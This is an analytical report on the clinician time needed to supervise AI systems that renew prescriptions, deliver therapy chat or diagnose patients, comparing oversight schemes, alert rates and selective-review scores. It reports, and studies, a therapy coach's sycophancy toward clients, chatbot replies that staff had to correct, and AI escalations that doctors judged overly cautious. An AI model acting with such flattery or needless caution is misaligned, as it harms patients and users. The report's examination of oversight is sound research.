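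The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. If a case is complex or the information conflicts, it has to send the request to a doctor.

News reports differ on how many renewals doctors must check first. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the figure as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Medical Economics (2026) also reports 250 decisions per drug class. The contract itself settles the question. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the figure is 250 patients in total:

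| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the AI system has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The difference matters for safety. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs, so 250 decisions in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews before any class left the first phase. If 250 patients were spread over about 190 drugs, doctors might see only one or two patients on a given drug, and none on some. Good results with common blood pressure pills would then help to release drugs that no doctor had checked.

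The 250 patients can lead to more than 250 reviews, because one patient may renew several drugs. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people come straight back for a second or third prescription.

Reaching 250 patients doesn't automatically end the first phase either. Utah officials have said that the system must first show consistent safety.

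Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients. If each patient renewed one prescription, doctors would do 100 reviews under the first description and 1,000 under the agreement. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the company may be describing a later version, but the agreement is the better guide unless Utah publishes a change.

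### Whether doctors agreed 91% or 97% of the time

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information about the rest, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

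Both figures are therefore correct, but they answer different questions. Applied to 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal and the first doctor agrees | 655 |
| First doctor wants more information, but the second finds renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither doctor finds renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| AI doesn't recommend renewal | 280 |

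For a clinic where one doctor signs off on each request, 91% is the relevant figure. The 97% also counts recommendations that the first doctor disagreed with but a second opinion supported. Recommendations that the first doctor accepted didn't get a second opinion. If a second doctor had independently disagreed with 9% of those, both doctors would have agreed with the AI on only about 83% of its recommendations.

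Neither figure measures how often doctors catch the AI system's errors. A doctor who approved every renewal without reading it would agree with the system 100% of the time. Doctors questioned 9% of recommendations, which suggests they were at least reading the cases, but we don't know how many of the other 91% contained an error they missed.

The doctors also work for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The state has started an independent review, which would be more informative if the new reviewers also looked at cases where the first doctor agreed.

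A separate update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes the disagreements between doctors and the AI system in roughly the first three months. Doctronic rated all of these disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. However, outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits to patients.

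### How much work would remain in the third phase

One doctor could supervise roughly three times as many patients as under full review if the doctor checked 5–10% of the renewals the AI system approves and every request it doesn't approve. Of every 1,000 requests, the system approves 720 and doesn't approve 280, so the doctor would review between 316 and 352, or about a third. The doctor could supervise 10 to 20 times as many patients only if 5–10% of all requests needed review.

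Even this assumes that an escalated case takes no longer than a routine one. Medical Economics reports that patients whose requests the system doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician, which probably takes much longer than approving a refill.

Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI system's clinical escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more requests. If that removed every overly cautious escalation and no others, a doctor would handle between 233 and 274 cases per 1,000 and could supervise about four times as many patients as under full review.

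A looser threshold would probably let through some requests that a doctor would have refused. The doctor could still catch these under full review, but in the third phase most would go straight to the pharmacy.

Pharmacists provide another check. Doctronic has to label each renewal as coming from an AI system, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a doctor. Their checks may well catch some errors, but the time pharmacists spend on them won't appear in a ratio of patients to doctors.

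### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected to the prospect of an AI system authorising refills without the necessary clinical oversight.

The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials said that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision and that the pilot was therefore already operating safely at the standard of care. They noted that the board's role is advisory and invited it to examine the agreement rates and escalations with them. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

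The state had a good argument against an immediate suspension as long as its doctors were reviewing carefully, but that argument is a weaker answer to the board's main worry about what happens when that review stops. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised this concern in May, warning that under such plans human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

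Critics also objected that the AI system can renew a prescription without the patient's full medical record. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has received, but not that their kidneys are failing or that a specialist told them to stop taking a drug last week. A doctor who signs off on the renewal lacks this information too. The 97% figure is the share of renewals that were appropriate given the information the AI system had gathered, so it can't count errors that occurred because both the system and the doctors lacked information.

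In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) decided that Doctronic should encourage, but not require, patients to share their full records or book a free telehealth appointment. The office argued that a strict requirement would hold AI to a higher standard than existing services. In ordinary clinics, a covering doctor often approves refills with little individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval.

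The comparison is reasonable, though the office conceded that it isn't a complete defence. A pharmacist may know the patient and can at least talk to them face to face. The pilot also focuses mainly on long-term conditions, where changes in test results matter most.

The office's claim that the drug list already excludes the riskiest cases is harder to accept. It describes the list as leaving out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but metformin, a diabetes drug, is on it, and the same memo notes that kidney test results are relevant to metformin. The memo also proposes tighter rules for several other drugs on the list:

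| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding before each refill; doctor's visit at about 90 days, then a review twice a year with current test results |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Doctor's visit at 60 days, then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; doctor's visit at 90 days |

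These safeguards would make the pilot safer, but they also take up doctors' time. After the first few months, 100 patients on apixaban would need about 200 physician reviews a year, even if the AI system handled all of their refills. A doctor could supervise many more patients who take allergy tablets than patients who take drugs to prevent clots, and a single ratio for all renewals would obscure that difference.

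Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so Utah will probably decide how much human review to keep.

In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

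### What companies have disclosed

Doctronic made several claims about its scale and accuracy in its proposal to the state, but it gave no figure for minutes per review or patients per doctor. The company said its chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats and its network included more than 100 physicians in Utah. These numbers can't be used to work out patients per doctor, because the chats come from all over the country and users talk to a doctor only if they choose to pay $39 for a video visit.

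Doctronic also said that its AI system had matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, and their top diagnosis in 81%. Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote the study. Its results aren't directly comparable with the Utah pilot's, because urgent care and prescription renewals are different tasks. Even so, a clinic shouldn't base its supervision ratio on a company's own accuracy figures. A doctor who expected to disagree with fewer than 1% of the AI system's plans would have been unprepared for Utah, where the first reviewer questioned 9% of its recommendations.

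Doctronic's price gives a rough idea of how little doctor time it could afford per renewal in the long run. The company charges $4, which it says covers the cost of checking the patient's identity and retrieving records. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour for a doctor, the entire fee would pay for 96 seconds of review. Unless the price rises or someone else pays, the company can't make money from renewals if a doctor spends several minutes on each one.

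K Health, another company that offers online primary care, involves a clinician in every case. Vedadi and colleagues describe how its chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A licensed clinician then reviews the transcript and deals with the patient, and the company doesn't issue a prescription or a bill without a physician's review. The chatbot can shorten encounters but not eliminate them. If it halved the time a clinician needed per patient, the clinician could see twice as many patients.

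Utah could easily obtain a real supervision ratio from Doctronic. Each month, the company must report how many requests the AI system accepted and denied, how many of those a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the AI agreed. It doesn't have to report how many doctors did the reviews or how long the reviews took, but the agreement allows the state to ask for other relevant information. With those two figures, the state could calculate how many renewals each doctor checks in an hour and whether doctors question fewer of them when they work faster.

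## Supervising AI therapy sessions

Unlike a prescription renewal, AI therapy does not give a supervisor a single decision to approve or refuse. A client may exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot over several weeks, and harm can build up slowly across them.

Grow Therapy tests its AI coach on simulated clients for this reason, according to Scult and colleagues. One asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking higher doses of a prescribed medicine to cope, so a supervisor who read only the first few messages would see a routine chat.

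An AI's tendency to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, can also do harm. In a mock conversation that Scult and colleagues use to illustrate their scoring, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The coach takes the client's side in every reply and eventually suggests dropping the friend. No single reply sounds dangerous, and a client who feels supported has little reason to complain. A therapist who knew that the client had already fallen out with several friends might spot the problem, but a stranger reading the transcript probably wouldn't.

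Other clients, such as someone who tells a chatbot that they are about to kill themselves, need help within minutes and can't wait for a weekly case meeting. In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, a study in which clinicians and people with depression helped design a chatbot in Hong Kong, the clinicians accepted that safety stops were necessary. But they objected that current systems switch suddenly from conversation to crisis hotline numbers, whereas a human therapist judges from moment to moment whether to escalate or stay with the client's distress.

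### Therapist time before AI chatbots

Guided internet therapy provides a human baseline. Clients work through about one online lesson a week, usually drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). A therapist answers their messages, reads their exercises and sometimes phones them.

*Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions* (Brunner, Støme and Kenter, 2026) covers 54 studies that reported how much time therapists spent on guided digital treatment. The median was 146 minutes per client over the whole course, which typically lasted ten weeks. The mean was 215 minutes, partly because one Dutch programme that added many face-to-face sessions took 20 hours per client. Ordinary face-to-face CBT takes roughly 450 to 900 minutes.

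Most of the studies counted only direct work with the client, such as calls, messages and reading exercises. Brunner and colleagues therefore asked nine therapists at an online clinic in Bergen, Norway, to log all their work on 95 patients in a typical week. The therapists spent 55 minutes per patient, including less than 15 minutes on the treatment platform. About 60% of the remaining time went to diagnostic interviews and medical records, and the rest went to meetings and exchanging information with colleagues.

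The table shows how many clients would fit into 21 hours a week, or five days at the 252 minutes a day used in the earlier examples.

| What the figure counts | Minutes per client per week | Clients in 21 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 54 studies | 15 | about 85 |
| Mean of the 54 studies | 20 | about 60 |
| Bergen, work on the platform only | 15 | about 85 |
| Bergen, all work on individual patients | 55 | 23 |

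The time spent on platform work in Bergen matches the median in the published studies, so the published figures may leave out most of the job. But data from nine therapists at one clinic can't show how much they leave out elsewhere. No therapist in Bergen carried a caseload of 23, either. They logged an average of 10.6 patients each, which would take about ten hours a week.

Individual trials report similar figures for direct work. In *Cost-effectiveness of internet-based cognitive–behavioural therapy and physical exercise for depression*, psychologists spent about 16 minutes per participant per week. The figure was 24 minutes in *The unified protocol as an internet-based intervention for emotional disorders*. Graduate students did most of the work in that trial, after a one-day workshop and with supervision every two weeks. A fair comparison with AI would also count their supervisors' time.

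By these figures, a chatbot could save only a limited amount of therapist time. If an AI system took over all the platform work in Bergen and nobody checked it, each patient would still need about 40 minutes of a therapist's time per week, so a therapist could handle 31 patients instead of 23. To raise that number much further, the clinic would have to shorten its interviews, records and meetings, or drop some of them.

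Adding software does not always save therapists time. *Working Alliance in Blended Versus Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioral Treatment* compared ordinary CBT for depression with a version that replaced some appointments with online sessions. Patients in the blended version made about three fewer clinic visits. Their therapists spent 944 minutes per patient, compared with 844 for ordinary CBT, but the difference was not statistically significant. Therapists in the blended version spent part of their time giving feedback on the online work.

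### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College in the United States has been developing since 2019. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

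Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group after four weeks and by 2.6 points in the waiting group, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review by the National Elf Service. The threshold for a clinically meaningful fall is five points. Dartmouth's often-quoted figure of a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms describes the Therabot group alone, so it includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Participants knew which group they were in, and some were also receiving other treatment.

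Staff read every reply Therabot sent, but only after the participant had received it. They contacted participants 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the research, checked all the messages himself at the start, according to O'Donnell's (2025) article in the Spanish edition of *MIT Technology Review*, *El primer ensayo de terapia con IA generativa arroja resultados prometedores*. O'Donnell adds that therapy chatbots would reach far fewer people if they all needed this much supervision.

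Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a separate process for emergencies. A model checked each chat for signs of crisis. When it found them, a flashing button let the participant connect directly to emergency services and crisis lines, and a member of the care team phoned or texted them. The chat with Therabot continued in the meantime. Jacobson told Hepburn that he would rather people kept using something they were already willing to engage with, even if they refused other help.

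Grow Therapy does the opposite and pauses the chat. The therapist then has the added task of deciding whether to restore the client's access. Neither account includes evidence on which policy keeps clients safer.

National Elf Service, O'Donnell and Hepburn all describe the monitoring, but none reports how many staff hours it took. The message counts allow a rough estimate. About 101 participants used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each. If the chatbot answered each message once, staff had about 26,000 replies to read. At an assumed 15 seconds per reply, reading them would take about 110 hours, or 65 minutes per participant.

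If participants sent all these messages in the first four weeks, staff spent about 16 minutes a week on each participant, roughly as long as a therapist spends on each client in guided internet therapy. If the messages were spread over eight weeks, staff spent about eight minutes. On these assumptions, one reader could fully review the messages of at most 80 to 155 active clients, not counting time for phone calls.

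Thirteen corrections in 26,000 replies is one in 2,000. Someone who spent 15 seconds reading each reply would find one about every eight hours. The 13 corrections cover only the errors that staff found, so we can't use them to calculate what share of all errors staff caught.

The trial also can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of supervision, because everyone who used Therabot had staff reading the replies and calling in emergencies. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the developers' warning that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis without clinician oversight. It adds that Therabot is still in beta testing, with several more trials finishing or about to start.

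### Clinician time in other studies

Few developers have tested supervision as close as Therabot's. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, found that most reported no human monitoring and only a handful had human oversight while people were using the chatbot. In one of these, trained counsellors supervised the VCounselor chatbot's replies in real time.

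The best recent measurement of clinician time comes from ieso, a company that provides therapy for Britain's National Health Service. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports on 299 people with anxiety who were given a six-part programme for up to nine weeks. AI models interpreted what participants typed and mostly chose replies that clinicians had written in advance. This makes a wildly inappropriate answer less likely than with a chatbot that writes its own replies.

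Clinicians spent an average of 96 minutes in sessions with each participant, and the total ranged from 31 to 200 minutes. Palmer and colleagues describe this as up to eight times less than estimates for care worldwide. The difference is smaller, about a third, compared with guided internet therapy, where the median was 146 minutes.

In theory, a clinician who spends 96 minutes on each client over nine weeks could look after about 120 clients in 21 hours a week. But research coordinators also phoned every participant once a fortnight and passed any concerns to a clinician. These calls took staff time, though not clinicians' session time, so a service that used the same ratio without coordinators would not be providing the same programme.

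Participants who completed enough of the programme improved about as much as similar patients who had received face-to-face or typed CBT. When the analysis included all participants, the result just missed the threshold for showing that the programme was no worse than typed CBT. The researchers, most of whom worked for ieso, matched participants to past patients instead of assigning people at random. The study is decent evidence that a clinician can support more clients when software delivers most of the therapy, but weaker evidence that chatbots which write their own replies would also need only 96 minutes of clinician time per client.

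Other studies describe the supervision but don't report how long it took. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, from the Charité hospital in Berlin, two researchers read anonymised transcripts twice a week, so a reply that the automatic checks missed could have gone unseen for three or four days. The researchers didn't measure how often those checks missed a risk or raised a false alarm. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of group CBT with a chatbot, therapists could view exchanges, and the system was set up to alert them to harmful content. They received no alerts, so the pilot doesn't show how well the detector worked.

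### What Grow Therapy reported

Grow Therapy's report covers far more conversations than any of these trials. The company instructs its coach not to diagnose, recommend medicines, change treatment plans or handle a crisis. Clients should take those matters to their therapist or to emergency services.

When the second model that reads each client message detects a lower-level concern, the system checks in with the client itself. If a client describes conflict with a partner, for example, it may ask whether they feel safe at home. It alerts the therapist directly only to more serious signs, such as active suicidal thoughts. Therapists can also open their clients' conversations whenever they like and switch the coach off for one client or for all of them.

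Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and sycophancy, and these scores partly determine which conversations the company's clinicians read. The clinicians review safety events first. They also read a larger share of the conversations that scored badly or ran unusually long, and a random sample of unflagged conversations.

Under this arrangement, reviewers noticed that the coach was siding with clients in accounts of their relationships, a problem that no crisis detector is built to find. The company traced this partly to the coach's memory. As the coach took in more of the earlier conversation, it increasingly adopted the client's view of other people. After the company shortened the memory, the sycophancy scores improved. The fix applied to every client at once, which a therapist could not have achieved by correcting one conversation.

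Reviewers judged flagged conversations to be lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. The scores are therefore useful, but they could still miss most of the poor conversations. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and reviewers would judge 40% of those and 10% of the rest to be poor. The flagged group would then contain 40 poor conversations and the unflagged group 90, so about 69% of the poor ones would go unflagged. That share would be the same whatever the underlying rates, as long as the fourfold difference held and the model flagged a tenth of conversations. If it flagged a quarter, it would catch a little over half of the poor ones.

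Scult and colleagues write that flagging captured "a substantial proportion" of quality concerns, but they don't give the share flagged, so readers can't check this. The report also omits the number of reviewers, the share of conversations they read, how many alerts therapists received, and how many crises the system missed. A random sample of unflagged conversations is the right place to look for missed crises, but the report doesn't give the sample's size or results.

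Reviewers were less likely to rate a low-scoring conversation as a problem when the safety system had intervened. Scult and colleagues think this is because the system had already steered the conversation in a better direction. That may well be right, but reviewers may also have been reassured by seeing the software react, and the report has no independent rating to distinguish the two explanations.

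Clients sounded more hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations and more motivated in 64.9%, according to the automatic scores. These results also need caution, because a coach that simply agreed with everyone might do well on both measures.

Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. Their examples of faults they found and fixed are still valuable, because companies rarely publish them. An outside team could better judge how many faults remain.

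### How many alerts a therapist would receive

Grow Therapy gives no alert counts, so the alert rate here comes from a smaller study, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026). It followed 125 people who used a Spring Health chatbot for two weeks. The company had set its detector to be very sensitive. Ten people triggered one alert each, and a clinician reviewed each transcript within two hours. None of the ten needed a phone call. Some had mentioned death in connection with a panic attack or a loved one, and others had described ordinary conflicts.

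Ten alerts from 125 people in two weeks is four per 100 clients per week. We assume that each alert takes 15 minutes to read and document. In a more demanding case, half of the alerts also need an hour of contact with the client, which means two contacts per 100 clients per week. That is roughly the rate with Therabot, where staff stepped in over safety 15 times among 106 people with eight weeks of access, or about 1.8 times per 100 people per week.

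| Clients using the chatbot | Alerts a week | Time if none need contact | Time if half need an hour's contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 100 | 4 | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 500 | 20 | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| 2,000 | 80 | 20 hours | 60 hours |

A therapist with 20 clients on the chatbot would get an alert about every nine days and could easily fit it in. A clinician who spent 21 hours a week only on alerts could cover about 2,100 clients if every alert were false, but only 700 if half of the alerts required contacting the client. The number of clients a clinician can cover depends much more on the time spent with those in real danger than on the time spent on false alarms.

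The rate could be higher among therapy clients, because Spring Health excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts, people with serious mental illness, and anyone already in therapy. But it paid participants to use the chatbot for an hour a week, and ordinary clients might use it less and trigger fewer alerts.

The hours in the table also don't account for when alerts arrive. If alerts arrive evenly around the clock, a therapist who works 40 hours a week will be off duty for about three quarters of them. Grow Therapy sends its alerts to the therapist's online portal and shows the client a crisis line at the same time, so at night the client has to rely on the crisis line for immediate help.

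Suppose a company instead wants a clinician to start on 95% of alerts within 15 minutes, day and night. Keeping one clinician on duty at all times takes 4.2 full-time staff, before holidays and sick leave. In the simplest queueing model, with reviews that average 15 minutes, the clinician on duty can be busy only about 12% of the time to meet this target. That is enough for about 2,000 clients, or 480 per clinician employed. These figures assume that every alert is false, and they would be lower if some clients needed an hour's contact.

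### Whether clinicians should review everything

In *AI-assisted therapy*, the psychiatrist Sabet-Sharghi (2026) wants clinicians to review each patient's work with AI regularly and in person. He asks patients to work with a clinician to define their problem before they use a chatbot. At later visits, he and the patient review the results, and he corrects distortions or slows things down. He considers this supervision the central act of therapy and thinks it determines whether patients benefit or are harmed.

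He bases this on his own practice and offers no data. Brunner and colleagues provide some indirect support, reporting that clients stick with digital programmes longer and improve more when a therapist is involved. But that research concerns human support in general and doesn't show that therapists catch a chatbot's bad advice by discussing the conversations with clients. A client can easily leave out the part that mattered.

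Scult and colleagues argue that a clinician who has to review every output will tire and miss important failures, and may end up making care less safe. Their evidence on attention comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of therapists. Their report shows that software can direct reviewers to conversations that went worse, but Grow Therapy didn't compare selective review with full review, so the report can't show that reading everything makes care less safe.

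They also argue that full review can't work at the scale required, but Grow Therapy's own numbers make this less obvious. The coach held about 8,100 conversations a week. If a clinician needed five minutes to read each one, the company would need about 32 reviewers, each working 21 hours a week. Treating therapists could instead read their own clients' conversations. More than half of the company's 25,000 clinicians have a client who uses the coach, so those clinicians would each have, on average, at most about 28 conversations to read in ten months, or roughly three minutes of reading a week.

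Fatigue is a much stronger argument against a central team that reads everything than against therapists who read their own clients' chats. A therapist who reads one conversation every week or two has far less to review than someone with hundreds in a queue. The therapist also knows the client and is better placed to notice one-sided agreement. However, that reading load is an average. Therapists whose clients write every day have more to read, and the number of conversations may grow.

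Neither kind of reading is fast enough for a crisis. Sabet-Sharghi's patients may wait weeks for their next appointment, so his approach would still need automatic alerts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* takes a middle position, with the amount of oversight depending on the task. It would leave standard information about sleep to AI but expects considerable human oversight of a diagnosis. This is sensible for tasks that can be sorted in advance, but an open-ended therapy chat is harder to sort because a conversation about sleep can turn into one about suicide.

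Full review may also affect what clients are willing to write. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* suggests that people with depression may find it easier to practise putting their feelings into words when nobody is watching. But Jacobson told Hepburn that participants in the Therabot trial felt they could let their guard down, despite having consented to staff reading their messages. They had volunteered for a study, though, and might have written less freely if the reader had been their own therapist.

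## Reviewing a selected share of cases and measuring what is missed

If clinicians don't read every case, they need a way to choose which ones to skip. Grow Therapy relies on automatic flags and a random sample, and Utah plans to let most refills through unread. In the general method, software estimates how likely the AI system's answer is to be right in each case. Cases scoring above a threshold go ahead, the rest wait for a clinician, and clinicians later audit a random sample of those that went ahead.

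The doctor in the earlier example could sign off every encounter for 2,100 patients at six minutes each. If the doctor audits only 5% of the safest half of encounters and accepts the rest of that half unread, the share reviewed falls to 52.5% and the limit rises to 4,000 patients. But the cases left for the doctor are mostly the harder ones. If easy cases take three minutes and hard ones take nine, for the same six-minute average, the limit is only about 2,750 patients.

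Safety now depends on the score as well as on the doctor, because a wrong answer that scores above the threshold goes straight to the patient. The share of cases sent to clinicians doesn't show whether a service is safe either. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents before companies deploy them, points out that this share says nothing about what happens to the cases afterwards. Leaving aside anything the audit corrects, the number of errors that get through is

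missed = A × e₁ + R × e₂ × (1 − d)

Here A is the number of accepted cases and e₁ their error rate, R is the number of reviewed cases and e₂ their error rate, and d is the reviewing clinician's detection rate.

### A score tested on 1,605 cases

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such a score on 1,605 cases from medical records and public benchmarks. In most of them, a small language model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and chose a diagnosis. The software then hid the diagnosis and the reasoning, and asked the same model whether the evidence collected was enough to support a diagnosis. Hiding the reasoning stops a fluent but wrong explanation from raising the score.

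The model rates the evidence on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient", which count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The software reads the probability that the model assigns to each level and corrects for any bias towards particular levels that appears even when the text is blank. The score is the average of the five values, weighted by the corrected probabilities. For example, a case with a 10% probability on the middle level, 30% on the next and 60% on the top one scores 0.875.

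On the main benchmark of 551 patients with common acute conditions, the AI system misdiagnosed 88. When Qiu and colleagues accepted the half of its diagnoses with the highest scores, three of the 276 were wrong (98.91% were correct). The other half, which would go to clinicians, contained 85 of the 88 misdiagnoses (96.59%).

If clinicians caught half of those 85 errors, about 43 would get through, plus the three that the score did not flag for review. If clinicians reviewed every case and still caught half the errors, they would miss 44 of the 88. Selective review would therefore halve the number of reviews but miss one or two more errors, and clinicians would have looked at most of the errors that got through.

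Almost a third of the reviewed cases would contain a wrong diagnosis, so clinicians would have little reason to assume the AI system is right, but they might still defer to it. Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's diagnosis on the review screen and showing only the evidence and a warning. This is sensible, but if making an independent diagnosis doubles the time per review, reviewing half as many cases saves no time.

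Two simpler scores did worse. When Qiu and colleagues ranked cases by the probability the model assigned to the words of its diagnosis, only 89.82% of the accepted half were correct. When asked to state a probability between 0 and 1, the model gave 0.95 or 1.0 in more than 60% of cases, so there was no clear way to pick the best half. Running each consultation five times and ranking cases by how well the answers agreed was as accurate as the new score but took five times as much computing.

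### When the method refuses to accept any cases

The method requires a hospital to run a trial on its own past cases before any case can skip clinician review. The hospital first chooses what share of cases to accept (half, in the study) and sets the score cutoff that separates those cases from the rest. It then calculates, with 95% confidence, how low the true accuracy on the accepted cases could plausibly be. If this lower bound is below 95%, the system tries five runs per case. If the bound is still below 95%, every case goes to a clinician.

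Qiu and colleagues simulated this 200 times for each group of patients, with a different random split between trial and test cases each time. The accuracy figures below are for a single run per case.

| Cases | Accepted diagnoses that were correct | Simulations that sent every case to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 551 with common acute conditions | 98.91% | 1% |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 96.67% | 0.5% |
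| 274 from nine groups of specialties | 55.47% | 100% |
| 181 with liver cancer, full records | 98.90% | 72% |
| The same 181, without radiologists' conclusions | 94.51% | 98.5% |
| The same 181, without any imaging | 84.62% | 100% |

For abdominal pain, most simulations needed the five runs, which raised accuracy to 99%. In one of these cases, a patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, but the AI system diagnosed only a passing gallstone attack in one run. That run scored 0.853, high enough for acceptance. The other four runs gave the right diagnosis. The score correctly reflected that there was enough evidence, but it doesn't measure whether the AI system has interpreted that evidence correctly.

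Repetition didn't help with the cases from many specialties. For one patient with tuberculosis of the central nervous system, three of the five runs found a positive test for it but diagnosed a different disease. A larger model raised the accuracy of the accepted half to 86%, but no version passed, even after Qiu and colleagues lowered the requirement from 95% to 90%. For the liver patients whose records lacked imaging or the radiologists' conclusions, the AI system often gave the same wrong answer five times, so agreement between runs did not indicate safety.

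With the full liver records, almost 99% of accepted diagnoses were correct, yet 72% of simulations sent everyone to clinicians. Each simulation had only 60 accepted cases, and one error among 60 reduces the lower bound on accuracy to 92.9%. Sixty cases were too few to prove that the system performed well, so the method often rejected it.

A pass is a modest standard because it allows up to one in 20 accepted diagnoses to be wrong. When Qiu and colleagues raised the requirement to 98%, more than 85% of simulations for both acute conditions and abdominal pain sent every case to clinicians. These trials had 150 accepted cases, so a single error was enough to fail. A hospital that wants a stricter limit therefore needs a much larger trial.

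These were retrospective tests, so no clinician reviewed a case and no patient received care based on a score. The study measured computing time but not clinicians' time. Its model was small enough to run on a single desktop computer, and stronger models might let a hospital accept more cases. Qiu and colleagues registered the study in November 2026, after completing the analysis, and one of the two lead authors works for a medical device company. Their counts support selective review of common acute conditions better than they support any particular ratio.

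A hospital also can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains that the statistical guarantee assumes new cases resemble the old ones, which may not be true at a new site. The paper also adds an alternative to accepting a case or handing it over, which is to ask the clinician one short question when the answer would probably settle the matter. A question about a dose could take seconds to answer, but a clinician in a hurry may get it wrong.

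### AI agents that review each other

A service can have several AI agents discuss a case before anyone calls a doctor, rather than scoring it once. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues assigned language models roles such as nurse, physician or specialist and arranged them in up to three tiers. Each agent rates the risk, states its confidence and reasons, and recommends whether to pass the case up. The next tier can accept the case or send it back, and the system can also request human input.

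This tiered arrangement of AI agents beat the other AI methods on four of five safety benchmarks. Removing the agents in the lowest tier lowered performance the most, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them everywhere. This makes sense because cases the lowest tier wrongly settles never reach the higher ones. Higher tiers turned back 15% of the cases sent up from the first tier and about 30% of those from the second. In a working clinic, those would be good cases to audit.

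The system flagged cases for human review more often when its agents' confidence was high, because it flagged them based on danger rather than uncertainty. A rule that sent doctors only low-confidence cases would miss some of these dangerous cases. For example, a doctor should review a recommendation to stop a blood thinner even when the AI system's confidence in it is high.

Six doctors also took part in a test with 20 triage scenarios. The system got eight right (40%) by itself and 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback, while the doctors alone averaged 51.8%. The feedback changed four answers, all for the better, but four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. Kim and colleagues' triage benchmark also scores answers by whether they fit a chosen ethical principle, such as fairness. If the 20 scenarios came from it, the 60% would be a poor measure of medical accuracy.

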